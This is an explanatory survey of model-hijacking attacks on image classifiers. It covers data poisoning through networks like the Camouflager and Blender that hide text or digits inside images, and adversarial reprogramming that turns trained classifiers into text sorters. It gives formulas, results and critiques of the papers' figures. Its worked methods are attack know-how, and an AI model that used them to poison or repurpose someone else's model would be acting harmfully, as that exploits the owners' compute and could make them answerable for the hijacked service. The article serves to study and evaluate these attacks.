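# Cross-modal model hijacking: making an image classifier perform a language task

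## What it means to hijack an image classifier

Model hijacking is an attack in which an outsider makes a machine learning model perform a task that its owner never intended. The victim model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "airplane" or "horse". The owner trained it to sort pictures, which is its original task. In the cross-modal form of the attack, the task the attacker wants done, called the hijacking task, uses a different modality, or kind of data, in this case text. The classifier still receives only pictures and returns only the names of things in pictures, but the attacker uses it to sort reviews by star rating or news articles by topic.

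Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024), in *Vera Verto*, hijacked an image classifier to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. One review, about the "worst dental office I ever been", has a rating of one star. The attacker passes the review's text and a small photograph of a horse (the container image) to a network called the Blender, which produces a new picture (the fused image). The fused image still looks like the horse, apart from some faint artifacts, but its pixels carry numerical traces of the text. The attacker submits it to the victim model as any customer might submit a photo. If the attack works, the model returns "airplane". The attacker looks up "airplane" in a private table and finds the review's rating, "1 star".

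The model gives that answer because of how the attacker prepared its training data, not because of anything in the picture of the horse. Before the owner trained the model, the attacker made 5,000 fused images from reviews with known ratings and mixed them with 50,000 genuine training pictures. The attacker labelled every fused image made from a one-star review "airplane", whatever its container showed. For example, three fused images contain the same sentence from the dental review but use a bird, a dog and a horse as containers, and all three have the label "airplane".

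*Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) claims that hijacking harms the model's owner in two ways, and later attack papers repeat both claims. The first harm is parasitic computing, in which the attacker uses for free a model that the owner pays to run. The second is accountability, since the owner could take the blame if the hijacked model provides an illegal or unethical service.

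### Why an attacker can reuse the classes

Given a picture, an image classifier computes a list of numbers, one for each class, representing its confidence that the picture belongs there. Its answer is the class with the highest number. The victim model in the example was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, so its list has ten entries. People label the first entry "airplane" and the second "automobile", but the network doesn't contain these names, and its arithmetic would be the same with any others.

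The training data determine which output entry stands for airplanes. During training, the network receives labeled pictures, a loss function measures how far its ten numbers are from each label, and an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss over the whole set. No step checks that a label makes sense. If the fused one-star reviews all carry the first label, the loss falls when the network raises its first number for either an airplane or the traces of a one-star review. One entry can serve both purposes as long as the network can tell fused pictures from genuine ones, so that it still classifies a real horse as a horse. According to Zhang and colleagues, their victim models keep their accuracy on ordinary pictures because the features of the fused images are distinct enough from those of the originals.

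The label mapping is the attacker's private table, which pairs each class of the hijacking task with one or more classes of the original task. The attacker can choose any pairs but must keep them the same throughout. In the first hijacking paper, which hid one image task inside another, Salem and colleagues matched the first class of one task with the first class of the other, the second with the second, and so on. The samples in *Vera Verto* fit this ordering. One star, the lowest rating, is paired with airplane, the first class in CIFAR-10. When the victim model classifies handwritten digits, five stars is paired with 4, the fifth digit counting from zero. By the same rule, two to five stars on CIFAR-10 would be automobile, bird, cat and deer, and horse would not be used in the hijacking task.

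Reusing classes in this way is older than hijacking by poisoning. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made classifiers of everyday objects count the squares in a picture, with "white shark" standing for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. Those classifiers had 1,000 classes, far more than the counting task needed. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, assigned ten original classes to each class of the new task and accepted any of the ten as the answer, because earlier work and their own trials showed better accuracy with several classes than with one. With a one-to-one mapping, the hijacking task can have no more classes than the original task, a limit that some later attacks are designed to remove.

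The whole arrangement fits in a short formula. Let *t* be the text, *h* the step that turns text into a picture, *f* the victim model and *m* the label mapping, read from the original classes to the new ones. The attacker's text classifier is then

*m*( *f*( *h*( *t* ) ) ).

In the example, *h* produces the fused horse, *f* returns "airplane" and *m* turns that into "1 star". The attacker always controls *m* and *h*. Whether they can also influence *f* depends on their access.

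### Two routes into the model

An attacker can change *f* through data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to a model's training data to change what it learns. The attacker needs a way to add the examples before training and the ability to submit pictures afterwards and see the answers, but does not need to know the model's architecture or weights. Salem and colleagues consider model owners who collect data from many parties, as in federated learning, where several participants train one model jointly. In *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a small synthetic dataset on an open platform, and the victim downloads it to adapt an existing model quickly and cheaply. Because the downloaded file is the training set, the attacker does not have to add anything to the victim's own collection.

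The attacker must also control the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, treats control over labels as a separate capability because in some settings outsiders submit the examples and someone else labels them. An honest labeler who received the fused horse would label it "horse", and the model would not learn the language task from it.

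An attacker who gets access to the model only after training must leave *f* unchanged and rely entirely on *h*. In this attack, called adversarial reprogramming, the attacker transforms the inputs and reinterprets the outputs. Elsayed and colleagues placed the small picture of squares in the middle of a larger one and adjusted the border around it until the classifier's outputs, read through the label mapping, gave the right count. The same border then worked for every picture the attacker wanted to process. Neekhara and colleagues extended the method to text by learning a small colored patch for each word and tiling the patches into an image.

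Reprogramming doesn't require the attacker to interfere with the victim model's training, but both of these papers assume that the attacker has the model's weights while fitting *h*. After fitting, the many-to-one mapping of Neekhara and colleagues needs only the model's top answer. Zhang and colleagues count the need for the weights as a drawback of reprogramming that their own attack avoids. This criticism is fair to the two papers but too strong for reprogramming as a whole, since Neekhara and colleagues describe an earlier method that fitted its transformation using only the model's inputs and outputs.

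Researchers use the word "hijacking" in different ways. Salem and colleagues define model hijacking as an attack carried out through the training data. In *SnatchML*, Ghorbel and Bouzidi (2024) use the term for an attack on a finished model by someone with no access to its training. Their intuition is that an oversized network may have learned more than its intended task. Poisoning and reprogramming both count as hijacking in the broad sense of making a model do work its owner never intended. The practical difference is that poisoning changes the model itself.

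### Ordinary poisoning and backdoors

Most poisoning attacks don't try to give the model a new task. Often they aim only to damage it. In what Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, the attacker degrades the model on all inputs until nobody can use it, for instance by feeding it examples with wrong labels. Owners can usually catch this by monitoring standard measures of accuracy. A hijacker wants the model to keep working well, because a broken model is no use to them and a drop in accuracy would lead the owner to look for the cause. Accuracy measures would therefore be of little help in detecting a well-made hijacking attack.

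Backdoor attacks are more closely related to hijacking. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, to some of the training pictures and gives them all the same label. The trained model then assigns that label to any picture with the trigger, whatever else it shows. The attacker therefore knows the label before submitting a picture, whereas a hijacker uses the model to find it out. For example, the dental review and a glowing restaurant review can be hidden in the same horse photograph, and the model should assign the two resulting pictures to different classes. Salem and colleagues regard the backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the attacker's task is to assign every triggered input the same label. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply, saying that their attack uses no trigger and does not aim to cause misclassifications. The model's owner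 might dispute the second claim, since the hijacked model can classify a picture of a horse as an airplane.

Hijacking has no entry in the index of attacks that Vassilev and colleagues compiled in March 2025. It would fit best under what they call integrity violations, in which a model fails at its intended purpose and produces outputs that suit the attacker. They describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time. Hijacking by poisoning also requires both, since the attacker has to fuse the training sentences and, later, each new sentence before submitting it.

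### Attack success rate and utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the victim model's accuracy on the hijacking task, measured on disguised test inputs. To compute it, Zhang and colleagues take reviews from the dataset's test set, fuse each with a container image, submit the results to the victim model, use the label mapping to convert its answers into ratings, and count how many are correct. Utility is the victim model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from its original task after the attack, compared with the accuracy of a clean model trained without the poison.

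A poisoning attack has to achieve both high utility and a high attack success rate (ASR). A clean model has full utility but has never learned the hijacking task. Training only on fused images could produce a high ASR, but the model could be useless to its owner, who would then discard it. Reprogramming leaves utility intact because it does not change the model's weights.

An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. Yelp reviews have five possible ratings, so blind guessing gets 20% of them right, whereas on a task with two classes it gets 50%. Uneven classes raise this baseline, since a guesser can name the most common class every time, and the face dataset in the experiments of Salem and colleagues is very uneven. An untouched CIFAR-10 classifier would probably score below 20% on the fused reviews, because it would label the horse a horse, and "horse" corresponds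 to no rating.

The ceiling for the ASR is the accuracy of an ordinary text classifier on the same task, which is roughly what the attacker could have achieved without hijacking anything. Zhang and colleagues train their ordinary classifier on the complete text dataset, which for Yelp is 650,000 reviews, compared with the 5,000 they use for poisoning. On a CIFAR-10 victim model, the ASR is 68% for Yelp ratings and 94% for topics of articles from Sogou News, which also has five classes. The ordinary classifier is only one percentage point more accurate in both cases. It also finds exact star ratings harder to predict than news topics, so most of the gap between the two ASRs comes from the difficulty of the tasks and very little from the attack.

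On some tasks, very crude methods also come close to the ceiling. Neekhara and colleagues use a version of the Yelp data with two classes, positive and negative. A neural text classifier trained from scratch gets 95.9% on it, and a method based on weighted word counts gets 92.5%. On news articles in four topics, their best neural classifier gets 92.1% and single-word statistics get 90.9%. An ASR of 90% on either task would be far above chance but would require little more than spotting keywords. Such a score on two-class Yelp also couldn't be compared with the 68% from *Vera Verto*, which also uses Yelp data, because telling praise from complaint is much easier than telling four stars from five.

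The ASR measures the Blender and the victim model together, so even an ASR at its upper limit doesn't show which network interpreted the text. The Blender contains BERT, a language model that the attacker has already trained on the hijacking dataset.

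## The same-modality attack: hiding one image task inside another

An attacker whose own task also uses images does not need a language model. Salem and colleagues started with this simpler case, hiding handwritten digits inside photographs of animals and vehicles. The Blender is a later adaptation of their design to text.

The crudest way to hijack the model is to add the digits to the training data as they are, with a label such as "airplane" on every zero. Salem and colleagues call this the naive attack. It works very well, but an owner who looks through the training pictures will find thousands of handwritten digits among the photographs. They therefore use the naive attack as a ceiling for the attack success rate (ASR) and set four requirements for a proper hijacking:

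1. The hijacked model does its original task about as well as a clean model, or better.
2. The poison looks like the container images.
3. The hijacked model classifies fused images correctly on the hijacking task.
4. The hijacked model does little better than chance on hijacking inputs that the attacker has not disguised.

The first and third requirements are utility and ASR under other names. The fourth matters because an owner who suspects that someone has taught the model to read digits might test it on some. A model that meets this requirement would read them no better than a clean model would. The naive attack fails the second and fourth requirements because it trains the model on bare digits.

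### The Camouflager

The Camouflager, the network that disguises the digits, has two encoders and one decoder. One encoder takes the container image and the other takes the hijacking image. Both have the same four convolutional layers, each of which slides 4-by-4 filters over its input and records where certain patterns occur. The number of filters doubles with each layer, from 12 to 96. Each encoder turns its image into a compact code. The Camouflager joins the two codes end to end and passes them to the decoder, whose four layers (96, 48, 24 and 3 filters) build the fused image. The three filters in the last layer produce its red, green and blue channels.

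If *x* is the container image, *y* the hijacking image and *z* the fused image, then

*z* = *D*( *E*₁(*x*) ‖ *E*₂(*y*) ),

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the encoders, *D* is the decoder and ‖ stands for joining the codes.

Nothing in this layout makes *z* look like *x* or carry any trace of *y*. That comes from the training losses. The visual loss is the distance between the fused image and its container, pixel by pixel:

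visual loss = | *z* − *x* |.

The bars denote the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding entries. The semantic loss uses the same distance but applies it to embeddings. A feature extractor *F* turns the fused image and the hijacking image into lists of numbers, and the loss is the gap between the lists:

semantic loss = | *F*(*z*) − *F*(*y*) |.

In the Chameleon attack, the basic version, the attacker trains both encoders and the decoder together to minimize the sum of the two losses. The losses conflict because a perfect copy of the horse would have a visual loss of zero but the embedding of a horse, not the digit. A compromise is possible because small changes to pixels can change an embedding a lot. The attacker pairs containers and hijacking images at random and reshuffles the pairs in every pass through the data, so that the Camouflager learns to hide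 any digit in any photograph.

### Why MobileNetV2 can stand in for the victim model

Neither loss includes the victim model. For *F*, Salem and colleagues used MobileNetV2, a small, publicly available pretrained image classifier, and took the output of its second-to-last layer as the embedding. The victim model was a different network, ResNet-18, and they assumed the attacker knew nothing about it.

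The substitution works because the victim model has not been trained yet. The poisoner only has to supply fused images whose classes some ordinary vision network can tell apart, and the victim model learns to tell them apart too by training on them with the attacker's labels. Someone reprogramming a trained network must instead find inputs that already produce the right outputs. The attack also worked on two other victim networks, GoogLeNet and VGG16, with an ASR above 99% for digits and above 70% for a harder task with faces.

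The choice of extractor still seems to matter. When Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, a faster network, the ASR for digits hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 99% to 80.7%. However, the hijacked model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 95.2%, well above the 89.7% of the clean model in the main experiment, which suggests that the victim model in this test started from pretrained weights. That difference could explain some of the drop in ASR.

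### Digits inside photographs

The hijacking task in the main Chameleon experiments was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images. The attacker trained the Camouflager on 10,000 digits and a small set of container images from the original dataset, then used it to produce 40,000 fused images to poison the victim model.

On a CIFAR-10 victim model the ASR was 99%, half a point below the naive attack. Accuracy on the original task was 89.2%, the same as under the naive attack and half a point below a clean model. The second victim model sorted celebrity portraits from CelebA into eight classes according to whether the person wore heavy makeup, had a slightly open mouth and was smiling. Its ASR was 99.5%, and its accuracy on the original task was 81.6%, 1.2 points higher than a clean model's. Salem and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning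 that the extra data kept the network from fitting its training set too closely.

The attack also met the fourth requirement. Both hijacked models classified bare digits correctly about 10% of the time, the same as random guessing among ten digits.

The evidence for the second requirement, that the poison blends in, is weaker. Salem and colleagues measured the distance from each of 1,000 fused images to the nearest genuine picture. The average was 0.51 for digits hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs, against 0.93 for bare digits. They describe this as about 82% less, but it is a reduction of 45%, since the larger number is 82% more than the smaller. On CelebA the distance fell from 1.2 to 0.77. In a two-dimensional plot, the fused images lie among the genuine ones and the bare digits lie apart. These results show only that a fused image is closer to a photograph than a bare digit is, which is an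 easy test to pass. Salem and colleagues list the visible artifacts as a limitation, and suggest that a deeper network or an extra loss for unnatural-looking pictures might reduce them.

### When the two sets of images are alike

Digits are easy to hide in photographs because they are simple and look like nothing else in the training set. Salem and colleagues next tried to make a CIFAR-10 model perform the CelebA task. The Chameleon attack had an attack success rate of only 65.7%, 14.3 points lower than the naive attack.

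They suggest two causes. A face holds more detail than a digit, so the Camouflager has more information to hide. Faces and CIFAR-10 photographs are also more like each other than either is like a digit, and in a two-dimensional plot of the three datasets they form one cluster, separate from MNIST. This similarity is harmful because the victim model can end up with two labels for nearly the same input. For example, a genuine horse image is labeled "horse", but the same image with a face hidden in it might be labeled "airplane", and the hidden face may hardly change the image's embedding.

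He, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *CAMH* that earlier hijacking attacks are restricted to pairs of tasks whose data don't differ too much. The digit experiments don't fit that description, since the most dissimilar pairs gave by far the best results.

The Adverse Chameleon attack adds a third loss that rewards distance between the embeddings of the fused image and its container:

total loss = | *z* − *x* | + | *F*(*z*) − *F*(*y*) | − | *F*(*z*) − *F*(*x*) |.

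To see what the new term does, suppose the extractor gives a single feature a value of 0 for the container, 10 for the hijacking image and some value *v* in between for the fused image. The semantic loss is 10 − *v*. The adverse semantic loss subtracts *v*, the fused image's distance from the container, which makes the total 10 − 2*v*, so moving *v* toward 10 lowers the loss twice as fast as before. Once *v* passes 10, the changes in the two terms cancel and the total stays at −10. The L1 distance sums the differences across features, so the same holds for the whole embedding.

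So the adverse loss acts much like doubling the weight of the semantic loss, except that it tolerates overshooting. Giving the semantic loss more weight might have achieved much of the same effect. Salem and colleagues weighted all their losses equally and mention weights only as a way to make the pictures look more natural. Shi and colleagues later gave each of their two losses an adjustable weight.

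### Which direction reached 73.7%?

With the adverse loss, the attack success rate between CelebA and CIFAR-10 was 73.7% in one direction and under 60% in the other, but Salem and colleagues contradict themselves about which was which. In their results section, they report 73.7% for the CIFAR-10 task on a CelebA model and 56.8% for the CelebA task on a CIFAR-10 model. In the introduction, the conclusion and two follow-up experiments, they give 73.7% for the CelebA task on a CIFAR-10 model. The introduction also has 58.6% in place of 56.8%.

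The two directions are evidently swapped in the results section, and 73.7% is the figure for faces hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs. That section pairs the 73.7% with a naive ASR of 80.0%. The earlier Chameleon test, which certainly used the CelebA task on a CIFAR-10 model, scored 65.7%, 14.3 points below the naive attack, so the naive ASR there was also 80.0%. A naive ASR should also be close to an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the hijacking task. Clean models scored 80.4% on CelebA and 89.7% on CIFAR-10, and the two naive ASRs were 80.0% and 86.8%. Finally, Salem and colleagues remark that in the weaker case the attack had 2.6 points better utility than the naive attack, and this happened only on the CelebA model.

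It is unclear whether the weaker figure is 56.8% or 58.6%. One is probably a typo for the other, with two digits swapped. The paper's bar chart does not give exact values, since its scale is marked in tens and no values are printed on its bars. The version that Salem and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2022 has the same discrepancy, as does Salem's doctoral dissertation (2022), *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models*. The code repository cited in the paper, AhmedSalem2's *Model Hijacking*, contains only a notice that the code will follow soon.

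With the directions corrected, the results are:

| Hijacking task | Original task | Attack | ASR | Naive ASR | Utility | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chameleon | 99% | 99.5% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| MNIST | CelebA | Chameleon | 99.5% | 99.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Chameleon | 65.7% | 80.0% | not given | 89.7% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Adverse Chameleon | 73.7% | 80.0% | 85.9% | 89.7% |
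| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Adverse Chameleon | 56.8% or 58.6% | 86.8% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

The gap in the last row is much larger than the two-point uncertainty. The attacker lost 28 to 30 points by hiding CIFAR-10 photographs inside faces instead of using them undisguised, but about six by hiding faces inside CIFAR-10 photographs. Salem and colleagues don't discuss this difference, perhaps because the swapped figures conceal it.

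The paper calls the loss of utility negligible in both directions, which is generous for the CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.9%, which means over a third more mistakes, and an owner who knows what ResNet-18 normally scores on CIFAR-10 could well notice. On GoogLeNet and VGG16, the same attack lowered accuracy by less than one point.

### How much poison, and how many containers

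In the main experiments, poison made up a large share of the training data. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures, so 40,000 fused images make up 44% of the combined data. For CelebA, Salem and colleagues drew 40,000 portraits for training, so the poison would make up half of the combined data. Few outsiders could supply such a large share of someone else's training data.

The digit task needs much less poisoned data. With 10,000 fused images, or 17% of the combined data, the ASR on the CIFAR-10 model was still 99%. The CelebA task was more demanding, and halving the poisoned data to 20,000 images reduced its ASR from 73.7% to 63.2%, while utility rose slightly to 86.7%. That ASR is lower than the plain Chameleon attack's with 40,000 images. Shi and colleagues saw the need for so many samples as the main weakness that their own attack should remove.

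The number of different container images also matters, though not in a simple way. Salem and colleagues varied it for the CelebA task on a CIFAR-10 model:

| Container images | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.7% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 60.5% | 87.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.7% | 85.9% |
| 10,000 | 65.8% | 87.4% |

Ten containers are clearly too few. The drop at 10,000 is harder to explain, and with only one figure per setting, it could be chance variation between training runs. The drop also makes it harder to judge how much the adverse loss helps. Switching from the Chameleon to the Adverse Chameleon attack raised the ASR by eight points, but increasing the containers from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by nearly as much, to almost exactly what the Chameleon attack had scored without the extra loss. Since 73.7% is the best result of the four settings, it is safer to treat it as what the attack can reach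 than as what an attacker should expect. Measuring distances by L2, which squares the differences, instead of L1 also gave a lower ASR on this task, 63.2%, but made no real difference for digits.

### Using a Camouflager again on CIFAR-100

Because the losses don't involve the victim model, an attacker can train one Camouflager and use it against several models. Salem and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, using the Camouflagers from the CIFAR-10 experiments without retraining them. The ASR was 99.5% for digits and 76.3% for the CelebA task, both slightly higher than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the original task was 81.8% and 78.6%, respectively, but they give no clean CIFAR-100 model for comparison, so we don't know how much the attack reduced utility.

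The result matters to an attacker because Salem and colleagues describe training the Camouflager as computationally heavy. However, it covers only reuse between similar datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small everyday photographs, and a Camouflager trained to imitate them might not work for a model that sorts X-rays. A new hijacking task would also require a new Camouflager, or at least further training.

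### The limit on the number of classes

Salem and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one label mapping limits the number of hijacking classes, but two of their experiments seem to exceed that limit. They use MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, to hijack a CelebA model that has eight. With only eight possible answers, the model could never classify two of the MNIST digits correctly, so the ASR could not go much above 80%, yet they report 99.5%. Either the attacker used only eight of the digits or the network had spare outputs, and the paper does not explain which.

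The proposed way around the limit is to query the model twice. Suppose the hijacking task has 50 classes, numbered 0 to 49, and the victim model has ten. The attacker sorts the 50 classes into five clusters of ten and gives each cluster its own trigger, a colored square in the corner of the picture. In the poisoned data, fused images without a square are labeled with their cluster number, and those with a square are labeled with the remainder of their class number after division by ten. To classify an input that belongs to class 37, the attacker first submits the fused image without a square, and the model should return 3, for the cluster of classes 30 to 39. The attacker then adds that cluster's square and resubmits the image. The model should now return 7, which combines with the first answer to give 37.

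This failed in practice. When Salem and colleagues tried it with MNIST on a CIFAR-10 model, utility hardly changed, but the ASR fell below 30%. The test was lenient, because ten digits fit into ten classes, and the ordinary Chameleon attack scores 99% on the same pair. The two-step procedure alone therefore lowered the ASR by about 70 points. Salem and colleagues do not say where the errors arose. Some loss is unavoidable because both steps have to be right: two steps that each succeed 55% of the time give about 30% together. The victim model also has to learn two different labels for nearly the same fused image, distinguished only by a small square, on top of its original task. A later attack by He and colleagues removed the limit, but it assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process, not just some of the data.

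## Reprogramming a finished image classifier to sort text

The Camouflager helps only an attacker who can act before the victim model is trained. In work presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2022, Neekhara and colleagues made already trained image classifiers sort text without poisoning any data or using a language model.

Their method extends the adversarial reprogramming of Elsayed and colleagues, who used a learned border, called the adversarial program, to repurpose image classifiers. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Six reprogrammed networks counted squares, read handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, and sorted CIFAR-10 photographs with 59% to 69% accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues then scrambled the pixels of the digits until they looked like noise, and all six networks still scored about 97%.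 This made text a plausible next step, because it suggested that the attacker's data might not need to start out as pictures.

### A square of pixels for every word

Neekhara and colleagues give every word in the vocabulary its own small square of colored pixels. The colors start out meaningless, and training adjusts them. To turn a review into a picture, the attacker looks up each word's square and lays the squares out from left to right and top to bottom. The word "terrible" has the same square wherever it occurs and whatever words surround it, so any use of word order has to come from the classifier.

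Each image is 384 by 384 pixels. With one word per square and squares of 16 pixels a side, it holds 24 × 24 = 576 words. The attacker cuts off the end of longer texts and fills up shorter ones with a padding word, which has its own square. The average movie review in the experiments has 247 words and fills less than half of the image. In early trials, larger squares gave better accuracy on short texts, so Neekhara and colleagues set the side length to the largest multiple of 16 that left room for the longest text in each dataset. A DNA sequence of 60 letters, for example, gets squares of 48 pixels a side in an 8-by-8 grid.

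A 16-pixel square in three color channels contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and the attacker has to learn all 768 for every word. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would require learning about 7.7 million numbers.

The published algorithm appears to contain a misprint. Let *k* be a word's place in the text, counting from zero, *p* the side of a square and *s* the side of the image. The algorithm puts the top left corner of the word's square at

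row = ⌊ *kp* / *s* ⌋, column = *kp* mod *s*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The column is right, but the row is not. Word 24 is the first that does not fit in the top row, so its square should start 16 pixels down. The formula gives 24 × 16 / 384 = 1. The second row of words would then cover all but one line of pixels in the first, and a full text of 576 words would occupy only the top 39 lines of the image. Multiplying the row by *p* fixes this:

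row = *p* ⌊ *kp* / *s* ⌋.

Neekhara and colleagues almost certainly used the corrected version, since an image of overlapping squares could not hold the 576 words they describe.

### Training the squares

To build the label mapping for the two-class Yelp reviews, the attacker first submits a blank image and ranks the classifier's 1,000 classes by score. The attacker then deals out the top twenty in turn, like cards, until "positive" and "negative" have ten each. The score of a new class is the highest score among its ten:

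*Z*(positive) = max( *Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*₁₀ ).

An earlier reprogramming method averaged the scores instead. Neekhara and colleagues found that taking the maximum made training faster.

A softmax function turns the new scores into probabilities. If the best positive class scores 6 and the best negative class scores 4, the review is positive with a probability of 0.88. Training then minimizes

*E*(θ) = − Σ log *P*(correct class) + λ‖θ‖²,

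where θ stands for all the numbers in all the squares. The first term is small when the classifier gives the right answer confidently: 0.13 in the example if the review really is positive, and 2.13 if it is negative. The second term discourages extreme pixel values. The attacker processes four texts at a time for up to 100,000 steps, which makes 400,000 texts. That is less than one pass through the 560,000 Yelp training reviews, but 16 passes through the 25,000 movie reviews.

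At each step, the attacker needs to know how the loss would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Neekhara and colleagues calculate this by working backward through the classifier's layers, so they need its architecture and all its weights.

After training, the attacker should need only the classifier's top answer, but the training loss does not guarantee that this answer will be usable. The loss compares the ten positive classes with the ten negative ones and leaves out the other 980. If the top answer for a review is "toaster" and "toaster" is not among the twenty, an attacker who sees only that answer cannot classify the review. Choosing the twenty highest-ranked classes at the outset makes this less likely. Elsayed and colleagues guarded against it more directly with a loss that used the probabilities of all 1,000 classes and so penalized any outside class that scored highly.

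### Accuracy on six tasks

Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed four networks trained on ImageNet. Three of them, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and EfficientNet-B4, are convolutional networks. (The description of the experiments lists EfficientNet-B7, but the results tables list B4, as does the sample command in the code's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Multimodal adversarial rerprogramming*.) The fourth, ViT-Base, is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into 16-pixel patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The attacker's squares line up with these patches because they are 16 pixels wide or a multiple of that.

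Two of the tasks are to tell positive reviews from negative ones, on Yelp and on the movie site IMDB. Two more are to sort news articles into four topics (AG) and summaries of Wikipedia articles into 14 categories (DBPedia). The last two use DNA, spelled out letter by letter. In Splice, the task is to tell whether a sequence contains one of two kinds of boundary between parts of a gene, and in H3, it is to tell whether a sequence wraps around a certain protein.

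For comparison, Neekhara and colleagues trained ordinary text classifiers from scratch. The Bi-LSTM processes a text in both directions, the 1D-CNN slides filters along it, and TF-IDF counts words or short phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the convolutional networks and these baselines, using the better of two TF-IDF versions.

| Task | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | EfficientNet-B4 | Bi-LSTM | 1D-CNN | TF-IDF |
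|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.3 | 89.2 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| IMDB | 85.6 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
| AG | 89.9 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| DBPedia | 96.3 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Splice | 94.5 | 95.1 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 72.2 |
| H3 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 78.9 |

The vision transformer beat the convolutional networks on five of the six tasks, including both DNA tasks, where it scored 95.3% on Splice and 82.6% on H3.

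Neekhara and colleagues call the results competitive. They are remarkable for networks trained only to name things in photographs, but the three convolutional networks are still mediocre text classifiers. They lose to both neural baselines on all four text tasks. They beat TF-IDF, a method based on word counts, only on Yelp, where ResNet-50 and EfficientNet lead by about half a point or less.

Splice is the more impressive result. Counting letters and short strings works poorly there, and three of the four reprogrammed networks beat the best baseline. The table of squares explains little of this, since the attacker learns only one square for each of DNA's four letters (apart from padding). The classifier has to use the order of the letters. However, the test set has just 490 sequences, so the transformer's two-point lead over the Bi-LSTM amounts to ten sequences. The baselines also had only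 2,700 training sequences. On H3, which has five times as many, the best reprogrammed network is four points behind the Bi-LSTM.

### Hiding the squares in a photograph

All these results come from images that look like colored mosaics, which an owner who checked the incoming pictures would notice at once. Neekhara and colleagues therefore also tried adding a faint version of the mosaic to a real photograph. If *x* is the container image and *h*(*t*) is the mosaic for a text *t*, the submitted image is

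*z* = clip( *x* + ε *h*(*t*) ).

The constant ε limits how much any pixel can change, and the clip function keeps the result within the normal range of brightness. The experiments set ε to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The attacker trains the squares for one particular photograph and then uses that photograph to carry every text. Training could take up to 200,000 steps, twice as many as for the open mosaics.

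| Task | Inception-V3, open | Inception-V3, hidden | EfficientNet-B4, open | EfficientNet-B4, hidden | ViT-Base, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 89.2 | 81.3 | 93.5 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| IMDB | 80.7 | 71.2 | 87.3 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| AG | 89.8 | 78.9 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| DBPedia | 95.7 | 81.5 | 96.8 | 79.5 | 92.8 |
| Splice | 95.1 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| H3 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 76.6 |

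Hiding the squares lowered these two convolutional networks' scores on the text tasks by 6 to 17 points. ResNet-50 lost 12 points on Yelp and 13 on IMDB. EfficientNet's error rate on Yelp nearly tripled, from 6.5% to 18.8%. The transformer's scores fell the least, but with the squares hidden they are still below those of TF-IDF on all four text tasks. An attacker would therefore sort the texts more accurately with TF-IDF, which is based on word counts and runs on a laptop.

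Splice is again the exception, losing half a point at most, while H3 lost about five or six points. The size of the squares may explain the difference. Both DNA tasks use the same few letters, but under the sizing rule a Splice letter gets nine times as many pixels as an H3 letter. A faint pattern should be easier to recognize when it covers a larger area.

Using one photograph for everything also weakens the disguise. Each submitted image might go unnoticed on its own, but an owner checking the query log would find thousands of slightly different copies of the same picture. The attack by Elsayed and colleagues had the same weakness when it hid scrambled digits and its program in a single ImageNet photograph. The Camouflager can instead spread its digits or faces over a thousand container images.

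### Fourteen topics from three classes

With its 1,000 classes, ImageNet leaves the attacker plenty to choose from. To see what would happen with fewer, Neekhara and colleagues restricted the attacker to the probabilities of three or ten ImageNet classes. Since pairing classes no longer works when the new task has more of them, they replaced the fixed label mapping with a learned one:

new scores = *M* × probabilities,

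where *M* is a table of weights with a row for each new class and a column for each available old one. For 14 topics and three old classes, *M* has 42 entries, which the attacker trains together with the squares.

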